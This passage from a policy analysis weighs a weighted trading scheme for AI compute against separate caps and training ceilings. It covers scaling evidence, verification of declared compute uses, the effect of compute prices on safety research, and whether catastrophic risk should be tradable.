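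In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high a score developers can reach after post-training, given the compute spent on pre-training. Using thousands of models from 2022 to 2026, they tested whether a pattern found in earlier models held for later ones. It held closely on four of six tests. In mathematics, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so a weight based on the earlier models would soon have been too low.

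Extra computing at the time of use further weakens the link between training compute and capability. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which favours halting frontier development), models that reason step by step matched models of similar scale with ten times as much training compute on some tests. A newer flagship model need not use more training compute either, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's.

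*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough correction, which is to add the logarithms of training compute T and inference compute I, each with its own coefficient:

capability index = a × log T + b × log I

This formula is incompatible with a fixed trading ratio. One more unit of training raises the index by a/T and one more unit of inference raises it by b/I, so a unit of training counts for as much as (a/b) × (I/T) units of inference. If a and b are equal and a developer uses four units of inference for each unit of training, a unit of training counts for as much as four units of inference. If inference then doubles and training stays the same, it counts for as much as eight.

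All these studies measure general ability, and danger is harder to measure. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 models for dangerous knowledge, defences against misuse and the severity of possible harm. The three rankings correlated only weakly or moderately (0.33 to 0.56). Twelve models are too few to establish how far the measures differ, but an evaluator who used only one measure could easily rank two developers in the wrong order.

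*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse should start from expected harm, which a damage-based ratio also requires. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber attacks but acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers. Data on biological weapons is even scarcer, and experts have not yet provided estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, which are a key input.

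Low weights for small models could be wrong as well. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 openly available models and found that the model size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated the compute needed for fraud, disinformation and similar campaigns, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. His estimates assume that small models are good enough for these campaigns, which he concedes nobody has fully established. The legitimate work he examined for comparison, such as predicting protein structures, took more compute than the harmful campaigns. A weight high enough to deter a fraudster would therefore burden a biologist even more.

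### Telling the uses apart

Unlike one-to-one trading, the weights give developers a reason to lie about what a computation is for. A developer who runs 10 units of frontier training but declares them as serving surrenders 10 allowances instead of 200. If auditors catch one false declaration in four, the penalty has to exceed four times the evaded amount, or 760 allowances, to make lying unprofitable on average.

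Research on verification offers some hope that auditors could catch large frauds. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Verifying these means checking that declared uses are what the operator claims and that there are no undeclared ones. States could eventually use six largely independent methods: security features in the chips, devices that monitor data traffic between them, sensors for measures such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. The technical methods will probably remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress.

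*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way for data centre operators to account for their use of compute. The operator records what its chips did, and inspectors check the records, partly by rerunning some of the work. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited training run. Outside measurements such as power consumption probably cannot reliably distinguish training from serving if a well-resourced state is trying to disguise one as the other. Limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips looks more promising, because large-scale training needs far more of this data flow than serving text does. Most of the methods the paper reviews need years of development.

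Inference is harder to supervise because it can happen in many more places. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling it. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

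These findings fit some of the three categories better than others. Inspectors with good access could plausibly tell a very large training run from ordinary serving. To tell frontier training from a large specialised run, they would also have to examine the model and its data. No sensor can detect whether a company plans to train later on the answers it is generating today. Even a perfectly verified declaration would not show that the weight assigned to that use is right. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, checking that developers follow a technical rule does not establish that the rule reduces the risk.

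A regulator could shift some of the burden of proof to companies by giving unexplained compute the highest weight. If that weight were 20 and the weight for serving were 1, a company that used 1,000 units and could show that 980 went to serving would owe 980 + (20 × 20), or 1,380 allowances. This would give companies a reason to install monitoring equipment and keep good records, but it would be hard on small companies, which could least afford to do either, and on customers who needed confidentiality.

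### What dearer compute does to safety

Any cap that binds makes compute more expensive, and developers use compute for safety research as well as for building more capable models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the effect in a model where developers race for a prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone:

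performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster. The constants A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, and the exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

If all the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely only when

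θ > α / β

Suppose developers respond to the price by halving both kinds of compute. Safety research shrinks, which lowers safety, but the systems are also less capable and therefore easier to make safe. Together, these effects multiply safety by (1/2)^(α − θβ).

With α and β both at 0.5, the turning point is a θ of 1. Take a developer with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1 against. If θ is 2, halving its compute improves the odds to 12.7 to 1 and cuts the chance to about 7 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1 and the chance rises to about 12 per cent. Real developers would also change the split between the two kinds of spending, which Jensen and colleagues allow for in their model. They could not prove the result in general, but the result held when they solved the model numerically for many combinations of values.

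Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. People who expect advanced AI to be much harder to control than today's models should expect more expensive compute to help, while those who think safety research keeps up easily should worry that a tight cap would leave that research too little compute.

The model also complicates the idea of charging careful developers less. Cheaper compute for one developer puts more pressure on its rivals, who may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found that an unconditional subsidy for a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely, while a very large unconditional subsidy for a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, suggests that price changes alone are not especially promising and that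 discounts for passing a safety audit are probably much better. An audited multiplier would give every developer a reason to improve, though those who failed the audit would still be under pressure.

Safety research could also have its own weight. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with half its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and the rest serving customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. Customers lose about two months' worth of services over 18 months. Gan says these figures result from assumed risks and are not estimates of real ones.

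If safety research reduces harm that much, its damage-based weight is negative, and a company should earn allowances by doing it. This would create the same problem as with nitrogen oxides in cities, where a negative weight would have rewarded plants for polluting. A developer could earn allowances by labelling capability research as safety research, since the two are often hard to tell apart. A weight of zero would encourage safety work without rewarding companies for exaggerating it, though they would still save allowances by mislabelling capability research.

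### Four designs compared

The regulator could fix a weight for each use, as in the example, or ask outside evaluators to set weights for each developer or model. It could instead give each use its own cap and forbid exchange between them, as New Zealand does with its targets for different greenhouse gases. Or it could keep fixed weights and add a limit on frontier training that extra allowances cannot raise.

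| Problem | Fixed weights | Weights from outside evaluation | Separate caps | Weights with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows faster than compute | Large runs pay too little | Weights can rise with size | One run can use the whole frontier cap | A ceiling per model stops the largest runs |
| Inference feeds training | Inference pays too little | Evaluators can adjust later weights | Large serving cap leaves room for it | Problem remains below the ceiling |
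| Little evidence for the weights | Errors affect every trade | New evidence can correct them, but companies can press for low ones | Errors affect only the original caps | The ceiling limits the damage from errors |
| Uses are hard to tell apart | Mislabelling pays | Mislabelling pays, and evaluators need access to models | Mislabelling frees room under the frontier cap | Mislabelling pays most near the ceiling |
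| Dearer compute may reduce safety | Depends on θ | Rewards safeguards directly | Depends on θ | Depends on θ |

The example gives a rough idea of how serious an error would be. The next table shows the highest harm each design allows if the true weight of frontier training is 20 and if it is 100. The ceiling is 60 units of frontier training, and the evaluators report half the true weight.

| Design | Most frontier training, true weight 20 | Highest harm | Most frontier training, true weight 100 | Highest harm |
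|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 110 units | 2,200 | 110 units | 11,000 |
| Weights from outside evaluation | 220 units | 4,400 | 44 units | 4,400 |
| Separate caps | 50 units | 2,200 | 50 units | 6,200 |
| Weights with a ceiling | 60 units | 2,200 | 60 units | 7,000 |

Fixed weights work as well as any other method when they are right, but far worse when they are wrong, because companies can put every allowance into the use whose weight the regulator has set too low. Outside evaluation does best when the danger is greater than anyone expected, as long as the evaluators notice most of it. If they missed all of the extra danger and kept the weight at 20, the result would be 11,000, the same as under fixed weights.

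Separate caps prevent the most trade. A company could not exchange 100 spare units of serving for 50 units of training for medical models, even though nobody thinks that exchange is especially dangerous. The ceiling allows it, but also allows a little more frontier training and, in the bad case, 800 more units of harm. Which is better depends on how much companies would gain from trade below the ceiling. The ceiling looks better if most of the uncertainty is about frontier training and most of the useful trades are among the other uses.

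A ceiling on total frontier training would still let one developer use the whole allowance on a single model. Under the square rule, one run of 60 units does 3,600 units of harm, while six runs of 10 units do 600 in total. The limit should therefore apply to the compute used to train each model, perhaps along with a limit on the total.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit without weights or trade. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, while companies would continue serving existing models. The ceiling is below the compute used for many models already on sale because it is meant to halt progress. A regulator running a market would probably set a higher one.

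Any ceiling becomes less strict as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. At the slowest of these rates, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after two years what used to take 9 × 10²⁴, so a ceiling of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ to prevent the same abilities. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better methods. Growth in hardware adds to the difficulty. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between rival countries and finds that more compute lets a cheat reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving others less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain the pause for only about 19 months.

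Weights would become outdated in the same way. If a regulator fixed them for ten years to give companies certainty, as Kyoto's negotiators fixed the rate for methane in each period, a weight of 20 could become far too low well before the ten years ended.

### Whether companies should be able to trade in irreversible harm

A tiny chance of an enormous loss can have the same expected harm as a certain small loss. If each unit of frontier training has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that counts as 20 million units of harm, its expected harm is 20, and cutting 20 units of serving offsets it exactly. But if serving causes only small harms, such as fraud and bad advice, the trade in the example, which increases frontier training from 50 to 55 units, raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth even though expected harm stays at 2,200.

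People who would allow such trades at a high enough rate can point out that refusing them at any rate gives the danger infinite weight. A consistent regulator would then have to ban serving a model too if its answers help to train the next one, because that adds slightly to the danger. Societies also accept small chances of disaster from dams, laboratories and nuclear power stations in return for their benefits. And doing without frontier AI might itself be dangerous. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk over time if standing still is not safe.

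However, a regulator cannot use experience to correct the weight given to a very rare event. Suppose the chance of catastrophe per unit is one in 100,000, so the weight should be 200. After 1,000 units of frontier training, the chance that nothing had gone wrong would be 99 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent if the weight of 20 were right. The regulator would learn almost nothing from a good record, and after a catastrophe it could not revise the rate and try again. Barnett rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because a model is easy to copy and a state could not convince others that it had deleted every copy.

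A yearly cap on expected harm also lets the danger accumulate. The AI Futures Project's example of a tolerable risk, a 1 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe each month, comes to 11 per cent over a year and 70 per cent over a decade. Ordinary pollution adds more damage each year, whereas each year's allowance for this kind of risk adds another chance of a catastrophe that ends everything. Many of the people who bear that risk neither sold anything nor gained from the sale.

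Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and note that governments guard against much smaller risks in the nuclear industry. Their comparison supports a very strict limit but not an infinite weight, because nuclear regulators license plants that have a small chance of a serious accident.

The better argument against trade therefore concerns who sets the level of risk and on what evidence. With a trading ratio, the chance of catastrophe rises whenever frontier developers outbid other users for allowances, and the only protection is the ratio itself, which nobody can check. A ceiling also accepts some chance of catastrophe unless it is zero, and its designers have to rely on much the same poor evidence. But a legislature would have to vote to raise it, and companies could not exceed it by buying allowances from chatbot operators.
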